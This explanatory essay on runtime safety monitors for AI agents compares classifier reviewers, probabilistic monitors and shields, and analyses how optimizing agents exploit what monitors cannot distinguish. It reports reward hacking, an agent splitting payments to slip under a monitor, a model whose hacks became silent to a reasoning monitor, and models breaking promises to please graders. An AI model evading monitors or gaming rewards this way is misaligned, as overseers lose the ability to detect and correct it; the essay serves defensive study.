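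Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The added context separates safe and unsafe actions that would otherwise be grouped together, since uploading code to a private repository may be routine while the same upload to a public one is a leak.

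Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. In another test, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so that result is weak evidence of the monitor's effect.

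By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the model that reviews the company's coding agent, Codex, receives a compact transcript that includes tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing context, though it rarely does. The tool results could in principle let it tell the two banking runs apart, but they also expose it to text that an attacker may have written.

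The reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent may work freely. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and received no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. It caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks that tried to run malicious code or send data out. When the test also included deletions and tampering with data, it caught 90.2%, although the researchers considered most of the additional misses minor.

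Trębacz and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee security. They found ways to mislead the reviewer in their tests, and they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn that an agent that hides its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look innocent.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's separate after-the-fact monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It flagged every incident that employees had reported by other means. That is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out any incidents that both the employees and the monitor missed.

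### The designs compared

| Monitor | What it sees | What it merges | Guarantee | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | events and hand-written conditions | cases that satisfy the same conditions | none beyond running the checks | safe household tasks completed: 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Progent | tool names and arguments | calls that fit the same rule | permissions never grow without approval | little change in tasks completed; 6% of rule changes need approval |
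| Agent-C | calls, results and selected tool state | anything the formulas don't mention | released calls comply with the formulas, if the state reports are correct | none found; more tasks completed |
| Rule rewriting (Alamdari and colleagues) | true-or-false facts from a labeller | events with the same labels | correct verdicts if every label is correct | depends on labelling errors |
| FIDES | confidentiality and integrity labels | all data with the same labels | labelled data reaches only permitted tools, if the source labels are correct | tools lost when labels spread |
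| CaMeL | a fixed plan and the origin of each value | values with the same origin | untrusted data can't change the plan | AgentDojo tasks completed: 77%, against 84% unprotected |
| Claude Code auto mode | user messages and tool calls | calls that differ only in earlier results | none | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked; 17% of overeager actions missed |
| Codex Auto-review | compact transcript, at the sandbox boundary | everything inside the sandbox | none | about 1% of reviewed actions denied; 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions missed |

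## What can be promised when the abstraction is learned from data?

Most of the monitors described so far check whether an action is allowed, but don't predict whether the run will lead to a hazard. A monitor can estimate the probability of a hazard from past traces by counting how often one abstract state led to another and how often such runs ended badly. The estimate's reliability depends on the amount of data and on what the abstract states leave out.

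### From counts to a risk estimate

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) build a monitor of this kind in *ProbGuard*, starting with predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the current situation. In one example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for ten minutes while the stove is on. This rule needs three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The three answers together form the abstract state, so there are at most eight abstract states.

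People choose the predicates, usually by taking them from the safety rule, and the data supply the probabilities. ProbGuard translates each trace into a sequence of abstract states and counts how often state *t* comes directly after state *s*:

P(*t* | *s*) = (steps from *s* to *t* + 1) / (all steps from *s* + number of possible next states)

The added 1 stops the model from treating a step as impossible because it is missing from the traces. ProbGuard adds it only for steps that the designer considers possible, so a crashed car still cannot go on to reach its destination. The correction has a large effect when data are scarce. If the robot left a state 28 times, always safely, and there are two possible next states, one safe and one unsafe, the model gives the unsafe one a probability of 1/30, or about 3%.

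The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current state. The risk of ever reaching an unsafe state is 1 if *s* is itself unsafe, and otherwise

risk(*s*) = Σ P(*t* | *s*) × risk(*t*)

Suppose in each minute away from a lit stove, the robot has a 30% chance of returning, a 60% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. If we count a return as a safe ending, the risk *r* of eventually exceeding the limit satisfies *r* = 0.6*r* + 0.1, so *r* is 25%. ProbGuard intervenes when the risk passes a threshold, by stopping the agent or adding a warning to its prompt.

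*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that does the counting while the agent runs. It updates its model after every logged step and periodically recalculates figures such as the agent's chance of success. Koohestani applied it to a bug-fixing agent, with hand-defined states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The system is a proof of concept, and the paper does not measure how accurate the predictions are. Such work is still rare. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists ProbGuard as the only study it covers that deals with probabilistic safety.

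### Tests in simulated kitchens and cars

For the household tests, Wang, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and learned a model of each task from 30 traces.

| Response | Risk that triggers it | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | above 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | above 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
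| Stop the agent | above 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | above 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | above 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Some of this improvement would occur even if the monitor stopped runs at random, because a stopped run can neither cause harm nor finish its task. With the 70% threshold, the monitor left 29.2% of runs unsafe, only slightly better than the 33.5% or so expected from random stopping with the same task completion rate (49.0%). With the 10% threshold, it left 2.6% unsafe, compared with about 7.1% for random stopping. Warnings gave the best compromise, since the agent could change its plan and carry on.

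The driving tests used Apollo, an automated driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios. With the threshold at 70% risk, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three scenarios, the warning came less than a second before. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, which is longer than the shortest warning, so that warning would be useless.

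The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, came when the alarm threshold was set at 30% risk. But at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. A monitor that always raises an alarm will be early for every crash, so this figure is not evidence that the monitor can predict crashes.

### Merged states and average risks

A Markov chain over abstract states assumes that the current abstract state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If a state merges situations with different risks, the model learns their average risk.

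Suppose the traces contain 100 occasions when the robot left the kitchen with the stove on. On 90 of them it fetched a parcel from the porch and always returned in time. On the other 10 it helped carry groceries, and 6 of those trips exceeded the limit. The abstract state doesn't record the purpose of the trip.

| Trip | Occasions | Violations | Actual risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
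| Parcel | 90 | 0 | 0% | 6% |
| Groceries | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6% |

A monitor that intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds 10% never acts, even though most grocery trips break the rule. With a 5% threshold, it would also interrupt every parcel trip. More traces would not help, because the estimated risk would stay near 6%.

The average also depends on the mix of trips. If half of next month's trips are for groceries, the overall violation rate rises to 30%, even though the robot behaves as before on each kind of trip.

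The published stove model has a similar problem with time. Its third predicate records only whether ten minutes have passed, so a robot away for one minute is in the same abstract state as one away for nine. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang, Wei and colleagues solve this problem by adding a countdown to the state. They acknowledge that an overly coarse abstraction can still bias the estimates.

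One way to look for such problems is to test whether earlier states improve the prediction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits one model that uses only the current state and another that also uses the previous one, then checks whether the improvement justifies the extra complexity. In 15 artificial datasets where the previous state mattered, this test rejected the simpler model every time. A second test, which compared only how long successful runs took, never rejected it. The paper advises withholding conclusions about reliability if either test fails.

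All of that validation used synthetic traces, so it doesn't show whether real agents pass. The test can also miss information that the abstraction discarded altogether. If the robot was in the same abstract state before both kinds of trip, and each trip counts as one step, the previous state doesn't help identify the trip's purpose.

### What a clean record proves

Even with a perfect abstraction, a finite number of runs leaves some uncertainty about the hazard rate. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without a hazard. If its true hazard rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The chance would be about 5% at a rate of 0.3%, and 37% at a rate of 0.1%.

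So the record is strong evidence against a rate of 1%, but quite compatible with 0.1%. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance, which is about 0.3% for 1,000 runs. At that rate, an agent that made 10,000 runs a day would still cause about 30 hazards a day. For 30 clean runs, the number of traces that ProbGuard learned from, the limit is 9.5%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same source as future runs. A thousand runs that repeat ten tasks provide much less evidence about an eleventh task than a thousand runs of different tasks would. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* notes that repeated runs can also share a prompt template or stored data, which makes them succeed or fail together. If the developer replaces the language model, or an attacker starts sending the agent emails, the earlier runs no longer support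 the limit.

A monitor can itself change the source of the data. ProbGuard learns from traces collected before deployment, but its warnings then alter what the agent does, as intended, so the monitored agent no longer behaves quite like the one in the traces. An agent that learns to get around the monitor would differ from the traces even more.

### Steps that never appear in the traces

The same arithmetic applies to a single step in the model. If 1,000 recorded steps from one state never led to the unsafe state, the chance of that transition could still be as high as 0.3%. More observations would lower this limit, but never to zero.

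To rule the transition out, the designer needs a further assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a common one: every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, the chance that a possible transition goes unobserved for 1,000 steps is at most 0.004%. If the minimum is 0.1%, that chance can be as high as 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 steps. Alternatively, the designer may know from physics or from the software which transitions can occur.

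Both assumptions are harder to justify for a language model's choices than for a board game or a simple machine. A model might make a particular destructive call once in a million runs, and nothing in its design sets a lower limit on such probabilities.

### What ProbGuard's guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a theorem of the kind called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With enough data,

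Pr(|estimated risk − true risk| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance that the data give an estimate outside it. Wang, Wei and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so at least 95% of the datasets that could have been collected would give an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth. That is a wide margin for a monitor that intervenes above 10% risk, because a true risk of 15% could be estimated as 5%.

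The theorem requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks, and a narrower guarantee for driving requires between 185 and 1,016. The experiments used 30 per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the monitors that produced the results above. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and present the tests as evidence of practical usefulness.

The requirements are high because small errors in the counts can become large errors in the final risk. In the driving models, a car often stays in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9% per step. Suppose that at each step it has a 0.001% chance of leaving for a safe state and a 0.001% chance of crashing, so the eventual risk of a crash is 50%. If the chance of crashing at each step is really 0.002%, the eventual risk is 67%, but detecting the difference would take an enormous number of traces.

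For driving, the researchers therefore dropped the added 1 and used the observed frequencies alone. This requires much less data, but it assumes that transitions missing from the traces never happen.

A larger dataset would meet the theorem's conditions on sample size but would not correct a bad abstraction. The theorem treats the true system as a Markov chain over the chosen abstract states, and Wang, Wei and colleagues state that it does not cover errors caused by an inadequate choice of those states. For the robot's trips, the theorem would guarantee only that the estimate is close to the average of 6%.

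### Planning for the worst plausible model

A more cautious monitor replaces each estimated probability with a range that the data support. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this for monitors that receive noisy observations of a system. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the ranges would give. In a simulation of two robots that must not collide, a monitor built on single estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the one with ranges almost always erred on the high side.

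The ranges protect against too little data but not against missing information. Skurka and colleagues also tested versions that withheld some of the system's variables from the learner. Their proof that the estimates converge to the right values does not cover these versions. In one of them, based on the game of snakes and ladders, the cautious monitor also made significant underestimates.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same caution to a shield. The agent chooses an action, and an imagined opponent then chooses the worst probabilities that the data allow:

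risk(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [ max over plausible P of Σ P(*t* | *s*, *a*) × risk(*t*) ]

The shield starts with a violation budget, such as 5%, and allows an action only if the worst-case risk afterwards is within the remaining budget. Suppose an action leads either to a dangerous state with a 50% risk of violation or to a calm one with a 1% risk, and the chance of reaching the dangerous state, estimated from data, is between 2% and 8%. The worst-case risk is 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 1% = 4.9%, so the shield allows the action. With less data, the range might be 1% to 12%, which would raise the worst-case risk to 6.9%, and the shield would block the same action.

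The paper proves that this shield is "sound", meaning that the probability of breaking the rule stays below the chosen limit, whatever strategy the agent follows within the shield. This is a different sense of "sound" from a monitor that misses no hazard. The guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, which the sampling method ensures with a stated confidence.

That covers agents that are still learning, because the ranges describe how the environment responds to each action, not which action the agent tends to choose. ProbGuard's chain combines the environment's responses with the agent's choices, so a change in the agent's behavior can make the chain wrong even if the environment stays the same.

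### When the shield may merge states

The theorem also holds when the shield receives only abstract states, provided that the states merged into each abstract state are interchangeable for safety. They must have the same safety labels and available actions, and each action must lead from them to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. If the probabilities are uncertain, the set of possible probabilities must be the same.

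An abstraction can satisfy this in one of the paper's test games, a version of Pacman in which the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The coins affect the score but not the ghost's movements, so the shield can ignore them. This leaves 4,624 abstract states, whereas the coins alone can be arranged in up to 2^28 (about 268 million) ways.

The robot's two kinds of trip fail the condition, since one leads to a violation 60% of the time and the other never does. Using ranges doesn't solve this if data from both kinds of trip are pooled. Six violations in 100 trips give a 95% range of about 2% to 13%, and 600 in 10,000 give about 5.5% to 6.5%, but neither range contains the 60% risk of a grocery trip. The designer would have to count the two kinds of trip separately, which requires knowing that the difference matters.

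### The tests and the cost of caution

The paper tested the shields on six simulated tasks: two versions each of Pacman, a grid with bombs, and a program that manages a media stream. The permitted probability of a violation ranged from 1% to 50%, depending on the task. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and compared the robust shields with one built on single estimates.

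With small and moderate samples, the shield built on single estimates often failed to keep the agent within the permitted limit. The robust shields met the limit whenever they could be constructed. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and results were averaged over three training runs. Alone, 15 episodes without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of 18%, so for the strictest limits the theorem is better evidence than the tests.

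The robust shields earned less reward when data were scarce, because they blocked actions that were probably safe. In the harder version of Pacman, the smallest samples left such wide ranges that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

Collecting that much data is easy in a small simulator. Taking 20,000 samples for each of Pacman's 4,624 abstract states requires more than 92 million simulated steps for each available action. A language-model agent that handles real accounts could not try every tool call that often in every situation.

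Another approach bounds the monitor's error rate directly, without first estimating every transition. *Learn then Bet* (2026) learns rules for when to intervene from complete runs, and proves PAC bounds on how often the monitor misses a failure or raises a false alarm. Bounding the miss rate still requires examples of failure. If a finished monitor catches all 50 failures in a fresh test set, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%, and a thousand more successful runs would not lower that figure.

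## Can an optimizing agent exploit what the monitor cannot distinguish?

A monitor's miss rate is measured on one collection of runs. An agent that learns from its results, or that developers keep adjusting, may soon produce different kinds of runs. This change matters less if the monitor has a worst-case guarantee than if it only performs well on average.

A sound monitor has a worst-case guarantee. For every strategy π that the model allows,

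Pr(hazard without an alarm | π) = 0

Training moves an agent from one strategy to another. If the model includes both strategies, the guarantee covers both, so training can't invalidate it. For example, the safety proof for the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

An unsound monitor has at best a good average:

miss rate = Pr(no alarm | hazard), for traces from a distribution *D*

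The monitor gives every trace in a bin the same verdict, so the miss rate is the share of hazards that fall into bins where it raises no alarm. The monitor's rules determine which bins those are, but the share also depends on the agent's behaviour, so the miss rate can rise from nearly 0% to 100% without any change to the monitor.

Optimization can still undermine a sound monitor by leading the agent into behavior outside the model. Some of the model's assumptions are more vulnerable to this than others. If the payment software really does handle one call at a time, the agent can't learn to violate that assumption, because it is a property of the software. The assumption that no supplier bills more than $300 at a time only describes the suppliers' habits. If the agent also places the orders, it partly controls the size of the bills, so training may change them.

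When the model is right, a worst-case guarantee can even make learning easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that must reach a goal in a small grid world without being caught by a moving adversary. The shield assumes the adversary always makes the most dangerous move. With this shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. According to the paper, the agent could concentrate on its task because it didn't have to discover by trial and error how to stay safe.

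### Ten low payments in a day

The sound payment monitor counts each low payment as $400, so it allows only two per payee per day. Suppose the company finds this too strict. Low payments in its records average $50, so it decides to count each one as $100, which still looks cautious. Middle payments continue to count as $1,000.

| | Sound monitor | Monitor based on averages |
|---|---|---|
| Amount counted for a low payment | $400 | $100 |
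| Low payments allowed per payee per day | 2 | 10 |
| Total if each payment is $50 | $100 | $500 |
| Largest possible total | $799.98 | $3,999.90 |

The company tests the new monitor on old records, which contain 200 days on which a payee received more than $1,000. On 199 of those days, at least one payment was in the middle or high band. The monitor catches all 199, because a high payment raises an alarm by itself and a middle payment raises one when combined with any other payment. It misses the remaining day, when the payee received four payments of $300, so its measured miss rate is 0.5%.

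The company then deploys an agent that earns reward for each invoice it settles and loses some for each blocked payment. Acme sends an invoice for $3,900. The monitor blocks a single payment of that size, but it counts ten payments of $390 as exactly $1,000 and raises no alarm. If the agent happens to split an invoice this way, it earns the reward, and training makes it more likely to do so again. Once all the agent's violations are split like this, the monitor's miss rate is 100%.

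The company's arithmetic was correct, since $100 was a generous allowance for the payments in its records. But those records date from when nobody gained anything by keeping a payment under $400. Testing on 20,000 old violations instead of 200 would only have measured the irrelevant 0.5% more precisely.

An outside attacker can shift the distribution too, as Kekatos and colleagues did when they planted text that made a stranger's account look familiar.

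### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about optimization with an incomplete objective. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can mention only some of them to a machine. They make four main assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- All attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another.
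- The machine's objective rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The machine optimizes completely, which means that it pushes its objective as high as it can go.

Their first result is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would improve its objective, so the state would not be final.

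This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person's welfare then falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. With invented starting values, optimization could go like this:

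| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but the total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was working well.

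The theorem is about an agent's objective, while a monitor restricts its actions, but the theorem applies to a monitored agent if alarms are the only way that safety affects its reward. In the payment example, the reward depends on settled invoices and blocked payments but not on how much one payee receives in a day. The agent will therefore pay one payee more in a day if that settles more invoices. The monitor blocks the eleventh low payment, which limits the damage to about $4,000 per payee per day. Losses could be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if the monitor allowed a bin that contains unlimited harm.

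Real training also stops well short of complete optimization. And some hazards don't free up any resource the agent could use, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the bad outcome. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. A sound monitor does something similar when it keeps a quantity that the agent's reward ignores within fixed limits. They acknowledge that holding the attributes constant is difficult when the set of them is large and unknown.

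The other way is to update the objective regularly so that it includes the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't destroy resources for no benefit. Without the second condition, the machine could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first update, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

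*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) extends this argument by showing that a small error in the reward can have a large effect. In its example, the agent gets the full reward for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A faulty reward also gives 5% of that amount for being at a useful intermediate step. The agent earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever, so it never reaches the goal. A designer therefore can't judge the likely damage from the size of the error, just as the 0.5% miss rate didn't indicate what the payment agent would do.

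*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves, from five assumptions, that an optimized agent puts too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. It also argues that the covered share shrinks towards zero as an agent gets more tools, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the effort spent on evaluation. That argument applies to evaluations that check aspects one by one, but not to a monitor that keeps a running total of payments, because a single total covers every combination of them.

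### What exploitation requires

An agent can gain from exploiting an abstraction only if some bin that the monitor allows contains a hazard that earns more reward than the safe alternatives. If every invoice in the payment example were under $300 and no supplier sent more than three a day, the bin "ten low payments" would still contain hazards, but an agent rewarded for paying the right amounts would gain nothing from them.

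Something must also lead the agent to the hazard. There are three main possibilities:

- **Feedback:** the agent tries different actions and learns from which ones the monitor blocks.
- **Knowledge:** the agent has a correct belief about what the monitor checks, perhaps from documentation, and acts on it.
- **Selection:** training, or a developer choosing between versions, keeps whatever scored well.

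An agent needs to represent the monitor only if it knowingly exploits what the monitor cannot distinguish. A developer who tries 20 sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces the most completed tasks and the fewest alarms may select an agent that splits invoices, although neither the developer nor the agent intended to get around the monitor.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for selection during reinforcement learning. Let *s* measure some trait of a run, such as 1 if the agent splits an invoice and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of that run. For any trait that can be read off from the run itself, the change in its average level is

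Δ(average *s*) = Cov(ω, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if runs with the trait tend to gain probability. The formula is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. It contains no term for what the agent wants or knows.

Suppose 1% of runs split an invoice, and each update increases the ratio of splitting to non-splitting runs by 10%. The share of runs that split an invoice is still only about 1.1% after the first update, but it reaches about 54% after 50 updates.

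In this example, splitting invoices directly earns the reward. Soubki and colleagues are more interested in traits that merely tend to accompany rewarded behaviour, which they call hitchhikers. They first trained a simple artificial strategy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a response's quality, but a trait more common in good responses spread, and one more common in bad responses declined.

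They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer that was correct 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The formula closely matched the change in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions over 100 updates. This supports the formula for a very small model and a simple trait, but it doesn't show how often selection produces hazards in large agents.

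The formula also implies that selection alone can't increase a trait that no run shows. If an agent never splits an invoice, training can't reinforce invoice splitting. In practice this is weak protection, because a language model gives some small probability to almost any sequence of words, and long training produces many samples.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally tested this in 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run, which was small and not part of any production model.

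During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. A monitor that looked for such terms would have reported much less hacking. But features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the count of suspicious words changed far more than the behaviour it was supposed to indicate.

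A monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot distinguish an honest solution from a silent hack, because the reasoning mentions no hack in either case. The penalty therefore let the model score higher by switching from open hacks to silent ones. The model need not have planned to hide anything to produce these figures, since training would favour silent hacks even if the model had no idea why they scored better.

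The report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also describes a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, caused the change. It also suggests that a monitor's miss rate is more likely to remain stable if its verdicts don't affect training, although a single pair of runs isn't enough to establish that.

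### Models that follow their grader

An agent can also exploit a monitor because of what it believes about the monitor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies models that base their behaviour on what they think a grader rewards, where "grader" can include a monitor during deployment. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

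To separate the two cases, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

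The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on the grader than the early version's did. It was not simply more dishonest, since it broke fewer promises than the early version when it believed that the grader valued honesty. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues used harmless preferences, such as the style of quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems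 to have made it more sensitive to graders in particular.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the model learned to cheat on tests.

These results come from models without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced the number of broken promises well below its original level in the early version. More importantly for monitors, the experiments changed beliefs about what a grader wants, not about which actions a monitor can distinguish. They show that a model may act on such beliefs, but they don't show a model finding and exploiting a mixed bin.

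The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports a related result for a newer model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. Whether the model games a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. Such an agent wouldn't need to test a monitor before trying to exploit it. But if its beliefs about the monitor are wrong, it may avoid a hazard the monitor would have missed, or attempt one the monitor catches.

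### Agents that stayed safe

An optimizing agent doesn't always find the gaps in an unsound monitor. Brorholt and colleagues report that agents trained with their sampled shields were statistically safe, even though the shields have no guarantee.

The agents did have an incentive to take risks. In one task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, so the best strategies are close to the dangerous ones. The agents also adapted to the shield. In that task, an agent trained with the shield had an average score of 6,912 (lower is better), compared with 11,371 for an agent that received the shield only after training. The first agent made much better use of the actions the shield allowed, apparently without becoming unsafe.

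Brorholt and colleagues suggest two reasons why their shields worked. With enough samples, missing transitions become rare. Each cell is also a cautious simplification, so the shield often blocks a dangerous action even if the sampling missed some of its consequences. Any gaps may then be too small for an agent to find, or there may be none, and the tests don't show which. The reported test of the one bouncing-ball shield with a known gap doesn't show whether an optimizing agent could find it, because the agent in that test acted at random.

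Optimization can also reduce the number of hazards, since an agent that loses reward for accidents learns to stay away from dangerous states.

By contrast, shields built on single probability estimates often failed to keep learning agents within the permitted risk when data were scarce. Together, these experiments suggest that whether an agent exploits a monitor's gaps depends on how large the gaps are and whether entering them increases its reward. They give no reason to think that every learning agent will find every gap. But a designer who has only tested an unsound monitor usually can't tell in advance whether an agent will exploit its gaps.

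### Do varied attacks defeat every fixed set of rules?

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, makes a more sweeping claim about rule-based monitors. Zhang sorts attacks into patterns, each consisting of some triggering tool calls and a forbidden call that follows within a few steps. If *p*₁ is the share of attacks with the most common pattern, *p*₂ the share with the next most common, and so on, then a monitor with *n* rules catches at most

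*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

of all attacks. On this view, no fixed set of rules of a manageable size can stop attacks that are spread over many patterns.

The proof assumes that each rule covers exactly one pattern. This may be reasonable for rules like those Zhang studies, which name a particular sequence of calls. But other rules cover many patterns. "Block any transfer to an unknown payee" applies whatever the agent did before the transfer, and the sound payment monitor covers every possible sequence of payments with one running total. The bound is a reason to avoid rules that each describe one known attack, but it doesn't apply to fixed rules in general.

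Zhang also tries to express the limit through entropy, a measure of how spread out the patterns are:

*H* = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(1/*p*ᵢ)

According to the paper, *n* rules catch at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of attacks if the entropy *H* is at least log₂(*n* + 1) bits. A single rule would therefore catch at most 50% of attacks when the entropy is 1 bit or more.

That is false. Suppose 90% of attacks follow one pattern and the other 10% are spread evenly over 1,024 patterns. Then

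*H* = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1,024/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 1.33 = 1.47 bits

One rule catches 90% of attacks even though the entropy is well above 1 bit, because a long tail of rare patterns raises the entropy without making the common pattern less common.

If the distribution of attack patterns has an entropy of *H* bits, the most common pattern accounts for at least a fraction 2^−*H* of attacks. When *H* is below 1 bit, a single pattern therefore makes up more than half of them. A monitor benefits from this only if one of its rules covers that pattern.

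Zhang tested the theory with eight rules derived from attacks on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo. The monitor caught 75% of attacks on one DeepSeek model, 69% on GPT-4o-mini itself and 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across eight models, detection was lower when entropy was higher (correlation −0.87). The two Gemini models had by far the highest entropy, but the correlation is also strong among the other six.

Eight models on one benchmark are a small sample, and Zhang calculated entropy only from attacks that the monitor missed, although the bound concerns all attacks. A monitor derived from one model's runs would also probably do worse on models that behave differently, whatever their entropy.

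The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also inconsistent. The 135 missed attacks consist of seven groups of six to nine attacks each, plus 81 that resemble no other. If each of the 81 counts as its own pattern, the entropy is about 5.9 bits. Zhang gives 2.81 bits, which is the entropy of seven equal groups without the 81 others. Eight rules could cover all the attacks if there were only those seven groups. With the 81 included, the best eight rules could cover 55 of the 135 attacks, or 41%, but the paper gives a limit of 27%.

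When Zhang derived new rules from Gemini's own attacks, detection didn't improve. The paper presents this as confirmation of the bound, but the monitor's detection rate was 6%, far below either limit, so the bound can't explain the lack of improvement.

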